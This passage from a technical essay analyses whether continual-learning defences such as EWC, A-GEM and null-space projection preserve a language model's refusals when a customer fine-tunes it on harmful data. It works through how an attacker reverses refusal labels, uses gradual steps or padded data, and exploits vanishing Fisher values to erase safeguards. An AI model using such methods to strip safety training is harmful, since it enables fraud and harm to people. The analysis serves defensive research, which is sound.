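$$\|Xw - y\| + \|Xw + y\| \ge 2\|y\|.$$

If $\|y\| = 1$ and the provider wants to keep the loss on the first task at or below 0.04, the loss on the second must be at least $(2 - 0.2)^2 = 3.24$. Strong and weak safeguards are different points on this trade-off, but for a given loss on the first task, no safeguard can bring the loss on the second below this bound.

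The same trade-off applies to a language model's probabilities of refusing and complying. The usual loss on a response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A model that writes the fraudulent letter at least 90% of the time refuses at most 10% of the time, so its loss on the refusal is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, that loss is about 0.01.

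In the theory's sense, the fraudster's data is as similar as possible to the safety training data, even though it may seem very dissimilar. Principal angles depend only on the inputs, and the inputs here are the same, so every angle is zero. This is one of the two cases in which Evron and colleagues proved that nothing is forgotten. But their theorem requires a $w^\star$ that solves both tasks, and none exists here because the two solution spaces are parallel planes that never meet. A provider who screened customers' data by measuring its angle to the safety data would give the fraudster's data the best possible score.

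Levinstein and colleagues note that joint realizability rules out collections of tasks "with inherent contradictions". Evron and colleagues (2025) say it excludes cases in which forgetting is beneficial because new tasks may directly contradict old ones. This reasoning makes sense for a pedestrian detector, where a new answer that contradicts an old one is probably a correction, but when the old answer is a refusal, the contradiction is what the provider is worried about.

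Goldfarb and colleagues' results already contain a milder form of the problem. When there are only as many weights as independent examples, each task has a single solution, and a random rotation almost always gives the second task a different one. That is why their formula $2\alpha$ can reach 2, twice the loss of an untrained model. The formula averages over random rotations, but someone choosing the rotation could pick the one that reverses every input, which is equivalent to keeping the inputs and reversing the answers. This gives a loss of 4, the most any rotation can cause if the data is spread equally in all directions.

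Strictly speaking, the two tasks are compatible. The fraudster's requests are not word for word the ones used in safety training, and a language model has billions of weights, so some setting of them could refuse all the old requests and fulfil all the new ones. Evron and colleagues consider such joint realizability reasonable for models with a great many weights.

But the bounds also depend on the length of $w^\star$. The 2022 paper assumes this length is at most 1, and the 2025 papers include $\|w^\star\|^2$ as a factor. Suppose two examples of length 1 are 10 degrees apart, and the correct answers are $+1$ for the first and $-1$ for the second. Some $w^\star$ gives both answers, but it needs large weights to separate such similar inputs, and $\|w^\star\|^2$ is about 132. If the model learns the first example and then the second, its loss on the first is 3.82, almost as bad as the 4 for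 identical inputs. The general guarantee only limits the loss on the first task to a quarter of $\|w^\star\|^2$, or 33, so the theory formally covers this attack but its bound is too loose to rule out the damage.

The objection is also weak because the theory defines forgetting as the loss on the old training examples, while the provider cares about requests that aren't among them. A large enough network might memorise the old refusals one by one, and so have zero measured forgetting, but still comply with every other request.

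### What remains without a common solution

The upper bounds in the table don't apply when the tasks contradict each other. If training alternates between $y$ and $-y$, the weights alternate between the two parallel planes. At the end of each cycle the model has a loss of $4\|y\|^2$ on one task and zero on the other, so forgetting stays at $2\|y\|^2$ however long training continues. With a random order, forgetting settles around the same value, because about half of the past tasks contradict the latest one. The negative result for the worst order still holds, because removing a restriction on the tasks can only help the attacker.

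Levinstein and colleagues prove that fitting a task with a penalty on moving the weights is equivalent to one gradient step on a substitute loss, for any task order and without joint realizability. One can therefore still calculate where the weights will go, but there is no longer a fixed point that every task brings them closer to.

The calculation is short for a single example. Let an input of length 1 stand for a harmful request, with $+1$ for refusing and $-1$ for complying, and suppose that safety training has brought the output to $+1$. In each round the provider trains on the attacker's answer, $-1$, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared distance from the previous weights. If $s_t$ is the output after round $t$, then

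$$s_t + 1 = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(s_{t-1} + 1).$$

With $\lambda = 9$, the first round only lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, but each further round removes another tenth of the remaining distance to $-1$, and after seven rounds the output is below zero. The growing schedule that is optimal for compatible tasks in random order does no better. If the provider plans it for five rounds, the output crosses zero in the fifth. This penalty protects the model's most recent behavior, which soon includes the attacker's earlier progress. A penalty that always measured the distance from the safety-trained weights would hold the output at 0.8 in this example, however often the attacker repeated the task.

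Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, looked at what an ideal continual learning method would need. Given any standard for doing well on a task, such as a maximum loss, each task has a set of weight settings that meet it. An ideal method must always find a setting that lies in all of these sets, which is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets have any setting in common. They conclude that ideal continual learning is in general NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also conclude that it generally needs perfect memory, meaning that it must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that the earlier tasks have not ruled out.

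The hardness result is probably weaker for simple models than it sounds. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model that must keep the error on every example below a limit. If the provider has stored all the examples, checking whether two such tasks share a solution is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The claim is easier to believe for neural networks, whose sets of solutions are far more complicated.

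Their argument about memory helps explain why rehearsal often works better than consolidation. Stored examples approximate the old task itself, while a penalty relies on a guess, often wrong, about where the solutions of the old and new tasks overlap. Levinstein and colleagues mention a penalty that retains past tasks completely in linear models, but it uses the full Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's outputs are to every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

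A method with perfect memory would defeat the attacker who uses a chain of small steps, because a solution to all 91 tasks exists and the method would find it, but it would not stop the fraudster. Suppose the standard allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ on each example. An output between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$ counts as refusing, and one between $-1 - \varepsilon$ and $-1 + \varepsilon$ counts as complying. These ranges overlap only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1, which is so lenient that an output of zero would pass as both. Under any useful standard, no output counts as both, so even a method with perfect memory has no solution to find.

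A provider can roughly test compatibility by training a copy of the model on the stored refusals and the customer's data together. If both losses become small, the two sets are compatible, although the model may still lose refusals outside the stored set. If either loss stays high, the data may be contradictory, or the training may have gone badly.

### Why a cap on task change does not help

Online learning, a neighbouring field, has guarantees that may seem better suited to an attacker, because some of them hold for any sequence of tasks. They usually concern regret instead of forgetting. In the notation used here, and leaving out any comparison with other learners, the average regret is

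$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \|X_t w_{t-1} - y_t\|^2,$$

which is the loss on each task just before the model trains on it. Regret measures how well the model predicts the next task, and forgetting measures how well it still does on the previous ones.

Forgetting and regret can move in opposite directions. In their 2022 paper, Evron and colleagues point out that a sequence of perpendicular tasks causes no forgetting but a lot of regret, while in their worst-case sequence the regret vanishes and forgetting approaches its maximum. In the example with steps of one degree, the total regret is 0.03, while the loss on the first task rises to 0.97. These add up to 1 because each projection splits the squared error into a part that shows up as loss on the new task and a part that remains. More generally, according to the 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues, the total regret for compatible tasks in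 any order never exceeds a fixed constant, so low regret does not indicate that the old tasks are safe.

Other regret bounds limit how much the tasks change instead of requiring a common solution, for example by capping the total distance the best solution moves over the whole sequence. These bounds allow tasks to contradict each other, as long as this doesn't happen too often. But they compare the learner with the best solution to the current task, and during adversarial fine-tuning the current task is the attacker's.

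Suppose the attacker reverses the answers once and then submits the same data for 100 rounds. The best solution moves only once, so the sequence fits within a modest cap. A model that stops refusing after the first round has a loss of $4\|y\|^2$ in that round and zero afterwards, so its average regret is $0.04\|y\|^2$. A model that keeps refusing has a loss of $4\|y\|^2$ in every round, so by this measure it is a hundred times worse.

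A cap on the change from one task to the next is no better. The attacker can go from $y$ to $-y$ in 20 equal steps, each of which changes the answers by a tenth of their original size. If the model fits each task in turn, its loss on the previous task is only $0.01\|y\|^2$ after each step, but its loss on the first task ends at $4\|y\|^2$, the same as after a sudden reversal. A useful cap would have to limit how far the customer's answers on protected requests may differ from those in the original safety training. The provider would have to enforce this limit by inspecting the data, which would make the cap a content filter.

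A cap on how far the weights move works differently. Let $w_{\text{safe}}$ be the weights after safety training, so that $Xw_{\text{safe}} = y$, and suppose that the provider never lets the weights get further than $\rho$ from them. Then

$$\|Xw - y\| = \|X(w - w_{\text{safe}})\| \le \|X\|\,\rho,$$

where $\|X\|$ is the most that the safety data can stretch a vector. The customer's data does not appear in this bound, so it holds for any dataset, in any order, compatible or not. To fit the reversed answers completely, the weights would have to move by at least $2\|y\|/\|X\|$, and a smaller cap makes that impossible. The cap restricts honest customers just as much, however, and it is only worth anything while the provider runs the training. In a neural network, moreover, the outputs no longer change in proportion to the weights, so the provider would need some other way to work out how much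 movement is safe.

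## Check the quadratic approximation behind elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one way to estimate how far a model's weights can safely move. It mainly penalises changes to the weights that matter for the old task, so it should leave honest customers more room to fine-tune than a uniform cap would. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) derives the penalty from probability theory, but each step of the derivation leaves out something that an attacker may be able to exploit.

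### From the old task to a penalty

Suppose a provider has safety data $D_{\text{old}}$ and a customer brings $D_{\text{new}}$. Ideally the provider would look for the weights that are most probable given both. By Bayes' rule,

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the new data. The distribution $p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}})$ is the old task's posterior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights in light of the safety data. A provider who knew it exactly could throw the safety data away.

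Nobody can compute this posterior for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the safety-trained weights, written $\theta^*$ here. This amounts to expanding its negative logarithm around $\theta^*$ and stopping after the squared term:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

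$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. There is no linear term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The next step replaces $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives, and keeps only its diagonal, one number per weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

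Here $x$ is an input from the old data and $y$ is an answer sampled from the safety-trained model itself. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ changes the model's probabilities a lot. The provider then trains on

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. They chose $\lambda$ by trial and error. A network with EWC learned a series of tasks made from handwritten digits with shuffled pixels and still performed well on the earlier ones. When they gave every spring the same stiffness, the network could not learn the second task properly.

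*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* argues that EWC should work because a large network has many good settings of its weights, so one that solves the new task probably lies close to the original weights $\theta^*$. Weights that suit a fraudster are probably also close to $\theta^*$, since safety training leaves the harmful knowledge in place and little has to change. EWC therefore has to heavily penalise the few small weight changes that do the damage.

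### What each step leaves out

In *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) treat EWC's penalty as an approximation of the old task's loss. The approximation stops at second order, so it ignores any change in the curvature as the weights move. It also drops the gradient, which is harmless only if safety training ended at a minimum. It uses the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, and the two are equal only if the model's probabilities match those of the data.

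Keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights act together. Suppose a hundred weights affect refusals only through their sum, and each has a curvature of 1. If a customer's data raises each weight by 0.1, the sum rises by 10 and the loss on refusals rises by $\frac12 \cdot 10^2 = 50$. The diagonal formula gives 0.5, so the penalty is a hundred times too weak in this direction. The formula also gives 0.5 if half the weights rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, so it needlessly penalizes a movement that leaves the loss unchanged.

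The estimate also depends on the old data. If all the stored refusals are in English, a weight that matters only for refusing in Welsh gets a Fisher value near zero, and fine-tuning on the customer's data can change it with almost no penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of each weight's importance by adding random noise to the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Noise spread evenly over all the weights hurt the score more than noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values, so these values at least partly indicate which weights matter. But noise restricted to directions in which the Fisher matrix predicted no effect did as much harm as the concentrated noise. They concluded that the method underestimates how much some weights matter. Someone who searched those directions for the most harmful one could presumably do more damage than random noise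 did.

### What a cap on movement buys

Suppose a model has a million weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in ten perpendicular directions and zero in all the others. A movement of length 1 in a random direction raises the old loss by half the average curvature,

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{10 \times 100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0005.$$

The worst movement of the same length is along one of the ten curved directions and raises the loss by $\frac12 \cdot 100 = 50$, which is 100,000 times as much. Adding random noise to a model is therefore a very poor test of whether it will withstand an attack.

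Even ordinary training does not move the weights in random directions. Peng and colleagues measured how the weights moved when a network learned a second task without protection. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the movement lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most. This made the forgetting about a thousand times greater than a random movement of the same length would, which in the example would raise the forgetting from 0.0005 to 0.5. They found the effect even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. They trace it to the old task's training, which leaves weight matrices dominated by a few directions. Both the old task's curvature and the new task's gradients pass through those matrices. These experiments involved no adversary, and the worst case in the example is still a hundred times worse.

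If the provider caps the length of the movement at $\rho$, the old loss can rise by at most half the largest curvature times $\rho^2$. To keep the rise below 0.1 in the example, the provider must set $\rho$ to about 0.045 if the customer can choose the direction, whereas a cap of 14 would be enough if the direction were random. The smaller cap also restricts movement in the 999,990 directions where it is harmless. EWC is attractive because a penalty weighted by the correct curvatures would leave those directions free.

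EWC even comes with a guarantee of sorts. Suppose training ends with a total loss no higher than it started with. Since $L_{\text{new}}$ cannot be negative,

$$\frac12 \sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 \le \frac{L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)}{\lambda}.$$

If the attacker's examples have a loss of 7 at the start and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the estimated damage cannot exceed 0.007, whatever the examples are. But the actual damage to refusals can be far greater than the estimate.

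### Why confident refusals get little protection

Consider a single decision between refusing and complying. The model refuses with probability $p$, and its log-odds are $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At log-odds of 7 it refuses 99.9% of the time. When $z$ changes, the log-probability of refusing changes at the rate $1-p$ and that of complying at the rate $-p$. Averaging the squares over the model's own answers gives the Fisher value

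$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) \approx 0.0009.$$

For any weight that acts through this decision, the Fisher value is $p(1-p)$ times the square of that weight's effect on $z$. This value shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

Suppose the attacker's data moves the log-odds from 7 to −7, so that the model complies 99.9% of the time. Treating $z$ as a weight, the quadratic formula estimates that the loss on refusing rises by $\frac12 \cdot 0.00091 \cdot 14^2 \approx 0.09$ nats (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The loss actually rises from almost zero to about 7 nats, nearly 80 times the estimate. The loss is almost flat around log-odds of 7 and starts to climb steeply only when the model is close to complying, which the curvature at the starting point barely reflects.

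Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found the same mechanism in image classifiers. Once a network classifies its training images correctly and confidently, the gradients nearly vanish, and so do the Fisher values of the last-layer weights that produce the right answer. They argue that this is a main reason for EWC's disappointing results. The problem should be common, since providers normally compute Fisher values at the end of training, on examples the model has already learned.

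Two consequences for safety training seem odd. First, EWC protects a less thoroughly trained model more. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an attacker trains until the total loss stops falling. A model that refused 99.9% of the time before the attack refuses about 1% of the time afterwards, while one that began at 88% still refuses about 30% of the time. Second, EWC can protect the wording of refusals much better than the refusals themselves. If the stored refusals open with "Sorry" half the time and "I can't" the other half, the choice between them has a Fisher value of 0.25, about 275 times that of the 99.9% model's decision to refuse.

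Whole models seem to behave similarly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers moved the weights of chat models in random directions. Refusals barely changed under small movements but collapsed abruptly under larger ones, whereas general ability declined gradually. A quadratic fitted in the region where refusals barely change gives little information about where that region ends.

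Considering only a single decision probably makes EWC look worse than it is. A real set of stored refusals includes some borderline requests, and a request on which the model is undecided has a Fisher value of 0.25. If one request in a hundred is like this, it contributes nearly three times as much to the average as the other 99 combined. Where the same weights handle borderline and obvious requests, including the borderline ones protects the model's refusals of both. A provider could therefore estimate the Fisher values mostly on borderline requests, but customers often have good reasons to change how a model handles those.

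### How far the approximation holds

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global continual learning*, call this condition the locality assumption. EWC uses information about the old loss only at $\theta^*$, so it works if later training stays within the region where that information is accurate. They tested this by raising the learning rate, which made the weights move further. EWC's forgetting rose from 15 to 23 percentage points on rotated digits, and from 39 to 59 on a set of small photographs. Replaying stored examples does not depend on the approximation, but forgetting under replay also rose on both benchmarks and fell only on a third. The experiment therefore supports the locality assumption, but less clearly than the paper suggests.

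There is also evidence that the quadratic approximation is good over quite a wide area. Lanzillotta and colleagues moved trained networks along the directions of greatest curvature and found that these remained steeper than random directions until the movement became very large. This shows that the formula picks out the right directions, but not that it gets the size of the loss right. In the refusal example, it picks out the right direction but underestimates the loss by a factor of nearly 80. Peng and colleagues found that a second-order formula captured the rise in forgetting, especially early in training on the new task. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) similarly reports that predictions were more accurate at low learning rates and broke down outside a ball around the old solution. All of these experiments used ordinary second tasks, whereas an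 attacker can keep training until the weights leave the ball.

Yin and colleagues give an exact condition for two tasks. Let $r$ be the distance the weights have moved, $\delta$ the error in the approximate Hessian, and $\kappa$ a limit on how fast the true Hessian changes. A small enough training step on the approximate loss is certain to lower the true average loss of the two tasks if the approximate gradient is longer than

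$$\tfrac12\left(\delta r + \kappa r^2\right).$$

They also show that when this condition fails, the true gradient can point in the opposite direction to the approximate one. The condition becomes harder to meet as $r$ grows and towards the end of training, when the gradient shrinks.

Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the average of the old and new losses falls. That is what the provider wants when the tasks are compatible, but when the new task is the fraudster's, the average can fall because the model refuses less and complies more. If the provider could use the exact old loss and weighted both tasks equally, the average in the single-decision example would be lowest when the model refuses half the time.

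### Repairs and what they cost

Implementations differ in how they compute the Fisher values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods. The exact method computes a gradient for every possible answer to every stored input, which is impractical for a language model that chooses among more than 100,000 words and word pieces at each step. Sampling an answer from the model instead takes less computation. The "empirical" Fisher uses the correct answer from the data, and a cruder version, probably the most common, squares the combined gradient of a whole batch of examples. On pairs of image classes learned one after another, the exact method reached 84.9% accuracy, the batched version 83.4%, and training without a penalty 69.5%. On an easier benchmark the methods did equally well, but the best $\lambda$ for the batched version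 was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another paper may therefore be far too large or too small if that paper computed the Fisher values differently.

The choice matters more for confident refusals. The correct answer is always to refuse, so the empirical Fisher value is $(1-p)^2$. At log-odds of 7, this is about 0.0000008, roughly 1,100 times smaller than the true value. Sampling answers from the model does not reliably correct this. With 500 stored refusals at this confidence, there is a 63% chance that the model never samples a compliant answer, and then the estimate is as small as the empirical one.

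*Fishers for Free?* (2025) shows that providers can skip computing the Fisher values and reuse the running averages of squared gradients that common training algorithms already keep. In EWC, these averages worked slightly better than the Fisher values, though the provider has to tune $\lambda$ again. But the paper tested only settings in which the network is given the task each input belongs to, because EWC does poorly otherwise. Van de Ven's benchmarks also provide this information, whereas a chat model isn't given a label showing whether a request belongs to the safety task or the customer's.

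The obvious remedy is a larger $\lambda$. The model in the single-decision example initially refuses 99.9% of the time. The table shows how often it still refuses after an attacker has trained it until the total loss stops falling. In the last column, $\lambda$ times the exact old loss replaces the penalty.

| $\lambda$ | EWC, empirical Fisher | EWC, true Fisher | Exact old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
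| 1 | under 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 60% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

A large enough $\lambda$ holds the refusals in place, even against this attacker. But refusals are the model's most confident behaviour, and a $\lambda$ that protects them holds anything the model was unsure about far too firmly. Suppose a customer wants every refusal to open with "Sorry" instead of half of them. With the true Fisher and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, training to convergence raises the share only from 50% to about 50.05%.

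A more complete Fisher matrix addresses the problem of weights that act together. Yin and colleagues discuss a version that approximates the interactions between weights, and say it usually performs better than EWC. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that, for image generators, a matrix built from a single direction is a good approximation. Such versions need more memory and computation, but may preserve more plasticity than the diagonal, because they allow changes to combinations of weights where those changes do no harm. They don't help with confident refusals. The example has only one quantity to protect, so the full matrix and its diagonal are the same small number.

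Liu and Chang repair the vanishing values. While computing the importance of each weight, they reverse the sign of the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, so that a confident correct answer looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. On one image benchmark this raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. On a series of tasks combining images and text it reduced forgetting considerably, and the network learned new tasks about as well as before. In the refusal example the importance becomes almost 1, and even $\lambda = 1$ keeps refusals above 99%. But the penalty no longer approximates the old loss. When the log-odds fall from 7 to 6, the penalty rises by about 0.5 nats, while the old loss rises by only 0.0016. Liu and Chang did not test refusals, and the penalty could also hinder changes that a customer wants, because a language model is confident about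 many of the things a customer might want to change.

The provider could also recompute the Fisher values during training. As the log-odds fall, the Fisher value rises, so the penalty gets stronger when it is needed. With $\lambda = 1$, if the provider recomputes the value at every step and keeps measuring distance from the original weights, the model in the example settles at about 82% refusals instead of 1%. But recomputing requires stored refusals throughout training, and a provider who has those could train on them instead. A variant called online EWC lets older importance values decay. If they shrink by a tenth with each job, only 35% of the original protection is left after ten jobs.

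Finally, the penalty could apply to the model's outputs instead of its weights. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the flip from 7 to −7, the KL divergence is 6.99 nats, almost exactly the true increase in loss. The customer's data can then change the weights in any way that preserves the chosen outputs, so the model may lose little plasticity. But the provider has to choose the requests on which to compare outputs. A penalty computed only on a customer's cooking questions would not detect a change in how the model answers questions about bombs.

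### EWC on language models

Bach and colleagues' experiments from April 2026 test EWC on refusals fairly directly. They fine-tuned three chat models on four ordinary datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. None of the data was harmful, so the conditions favoured EWC. They measured attack success on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and averaged the results over the stages of training and three random seeds.

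| Model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | KL penalty on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.4% | 33.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 14.1% | 17.8% |

EWC halved attack success on one model and made little difference on the other two. The paper says that EWC made LLaMA-3.1 less safe, but in its results EWC did slightly better on AdvBench. EWC did worse on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, where attack success was 31.0%, compared with 27.8% for plain fine-tuning. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs and stages. The order of the datasets mattered more. With two other orders, attack success with EWC on the same model was 15.5% and 12.8%. In the first of these, training on a random subset of the data without any penalty lowered it further, to 7.8%.

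Bach and colleagues may go too far when they conclude that a penalty meant to protect important weights does not address safety. They report neither $\lambda$ nor the data on which they estimated the Fisher values. If they used the customer's earlier tasks instead of refusals, the penalty was never designed to protect refusals. EWC also left average task performance within a point of plain fine-tuning on all three models, which suggests that the penalty was mild. The results do show that EWC with an ordinary set-up is unreliable even without an attacker, which is consistent with its modest score on Llama-2-7B in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. The KL penalty did no better, and it also had little effect on what the models learned in two of the three cases.

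Their own method selects the training data instead of changing the loss. It discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, computes the length of the gradient for each remaining example, and trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The discarded examples with long gradients are mostly questions with very short answers, which differ in form from the model's usual long replies. (Guo and colleagues, who found that removing conflicting examples did not help, looked at the direction of the gradient rather than its length.) Selecting data by gradient length reduced attack success to 10.2% on Qwen2.5, 18.3% on LLaMA-3.1 and 6.0% on Qwen3. Capping the length of each gradient reduced it only to 31.2% on Qwen2.5. A cap limits each step but not how far the weights move in total, and the model still trains on the same examples.

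Selecting data in this way looks more promising than EWC for honest customers. It is weak against the fraudster, however, because the median depends on the data the customer submits. If all hundred examples are fraudulent letters, the twenty or so that the method keeps are also fraudulent, and ten harmful examples were enough in the 2023 experiments.

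## Check what gradient projection guarantees after the first step

Gradient projection edits each update before it reaches the weights, without changing the loss, so the provider doesn't have to estimate how important each weight is. The best-known rule is A-GEM, from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018). It preserved refusals far better than EWC did in the honest fine-tuning runs of Alssum and colleagues. But its guarantee holds only for a small step and only on the examples the provider has stored.

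### The A-GEM rule

At each step the provider computes two gradients. One, $g$, is the gradient of the loss on the customer's data. The other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of stored safety examples. Training moves the weights along $-g$. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, this does not raise the stored loss to first order, and A-GEM lets the update through. If it is negative, A-GEM replaces $g$ with

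$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

This is the smallest change to $g$ that removes the conflict. Suppose for the moment that $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the exact gradient of the whole stored loss. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta \tilde g) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, \tilde g^\top g_{\text{ref}} + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, \tilde g^\top H \tilde g + \dots$$

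After the projection, $\tilde g^\top g_{\text{ref}} = 0$, which guarantees that the stored loss does not rise to first order. But the curvature term remains and can raise the loss however small the step is.

The provider can keep that term small. If the curvature never exceeds $\beta$ and no update is longer than $G$, each step adds at most about $\frac12\beta\eta^2G^2$. Over a training time $t$, defined as the step size times the number of steps, the total rise is at most $\frac12\beta\eta t G^2$. With $\beta = 100$, $G = 1$ and $t = 1$, this is 0.5 for steps of 0.01 and 0.05 for steps of 0.001. A provider who recomputes the exact gradient at every step and takes small steps can therefore keep the stored loss roughly constant, whatever data the customer sends.

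However, the stored loss is an average. GEM, A-GEM's predecessor, keeps a separate constraint for each old task and solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Chaudhry and colleagues replaced these constraints with a single one, which is much faster but protects each task less well. Suppose the provider has stored 100 requests, and the model refuses 99 of them 99.9% of the time and a borderline one half the time. Training could raise the refusal rate on the borderline request to nearly 100% while lowering it on another from 99.9% to about 50%, and the average loss would not change. An attacker who wants only one kind of harmful answer could pad the training data with refusals of other harmful requests. The provider could respond by treating each category of harm as a separate task, but this would require the extra computation that GEM does.

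### Little to project at a minimum

Safety training ends close to a minimum of the safety loss, where the gradient is nearly zero. A-GEM uses only the direction of $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a tiny gradient would be enough if it pointed the right way. This is an advantage over EWC, whose penalty fades as the model becomes more confident. But a gradient from a random batch also contains sampling noise, which makes up most of the gradient near a minimum.

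Take the model that refuses with log-odds of 7, or 99.9% of the time, and opens its refusals with "Sorry" or "I can't" equally often. The size of the stored loss's gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing is only $1-p \approx 0.0009$. A random batch of 64 stored refusals rarely contains exactly 32 of each opening, and a typical imbalance produces a gradient of $0.5/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.06$ on the choice of wording. So $g_{\text{ref}}$ points mostly in the direction that changes the wording. If separate weights control the two choices and the attacker's data pushes only on the decision to refuse, A-GEM lets 99.98% of that push through.

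As refusals weaken, the refusal examples contribute a larger share of $g_{\text{ref}}$. A-GEM lets through half of the attacker's push when the refusal rate has fallen to 94%, 6% of the push when the rate is 75%, and 1.5% when it is 50%. The constraint takes effect after the damage has begun, and even then it only slows the attacker. Computing $g_{\text{ref}}$ on all the stored examples would remove the sampling noise and, in this example, block the push completely.

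Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that the first-order term matters little in practice. They compared the actual rise in the old loss with the change predicted from the old gradient alone. The gradient accounted for little of the rise, and in some cases it predicted that the old loss would fall. They conclude that avoiding the old gradient can reduce forgetting only slightly, and that projection methods must work for some other reason.

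### Fixing the outputs on stored inputs

Null-space projection protects what each layer computes instead of the loss. A layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $X$ be the layer's inputs when the model reads the stored examples, and let $P$ be the projector onto all directions perpendicular to them, so that $PX = 0$. If $G$ is the gradient for this layer, the provider uses $GP$ instead, and

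$$(W - \eta G P)X = WX - \eta G (PX) = WX.$$

The equation holds for any step size, any number of steps and any customer data, because it doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion. On the stored examples, each layer passes the same outputs to the next as before, so the network's final outputs also stay the same. For this to hold, the provider must also freeze any weights that $P$ does not cover, such as the constants that layers add to their outputs.

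Projection does not guarantee that the layer's output stays the same for an input $x$ that lies partly outside the stored directions. If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W P$, its output changes by $\Delta W P x$, which depends on the part of $x$ outside those directions. If that part makes up 1% of the squared length of $x$, it is a tenth as long as $x$. The attacker then needs an update ten times as large to get the same effect as if $x$ lay entirely outside the stored directions, and projection does not limit the size of the updates.

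The null space may also be empty. Each layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama model takes inputs with about 4,000 components, and 300 stored requests of 20 tokens each produce 6,000 input vectors. These vectors usually have at least a small component in every direction. Practical methods therefore treat directions that the stored inputs hardly use as unused, which makes the exact guarantee approximate. The stored outputs can then change a little with each step, and the changes can add up.

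*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies null-space projection to refusals. Its method, GuardSpace, feeds harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and records each layer's inputs. It uses these inputs to split the layer's weights into components that matter a lot for such prompts and components that matter little. It freezes the first group and uses the second as the starting point for an adapter, a small trainable addition to the layer. A projector built from the same inputs cancels the adapter's effect on them. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 3.6% with GuardSpace, against 14.4% with AsFT, the best earlier method in the comparison. GuardSpace also gave slightly higher accuracy.

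GuardSpace builds the projector from prompts, so its guarantee is exact only for how the model begins its answer to a stored request. The later words of the answer pass through the layers as new inputs, which are protected only as far as they resemble the prompts. This may matter less than it seems, because a model that has begun with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse.

### Why new tasks hit the sensitive directions

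An approximate null space would do little harm if the updates that slipped through pointed in random directions. But, as Peng and colleagues measured, a new task's updates lean heavily towards the directions where the old loss curves most. In their analysis, the damage to the old task is a product:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\, \alpha\, \bar h\, \|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

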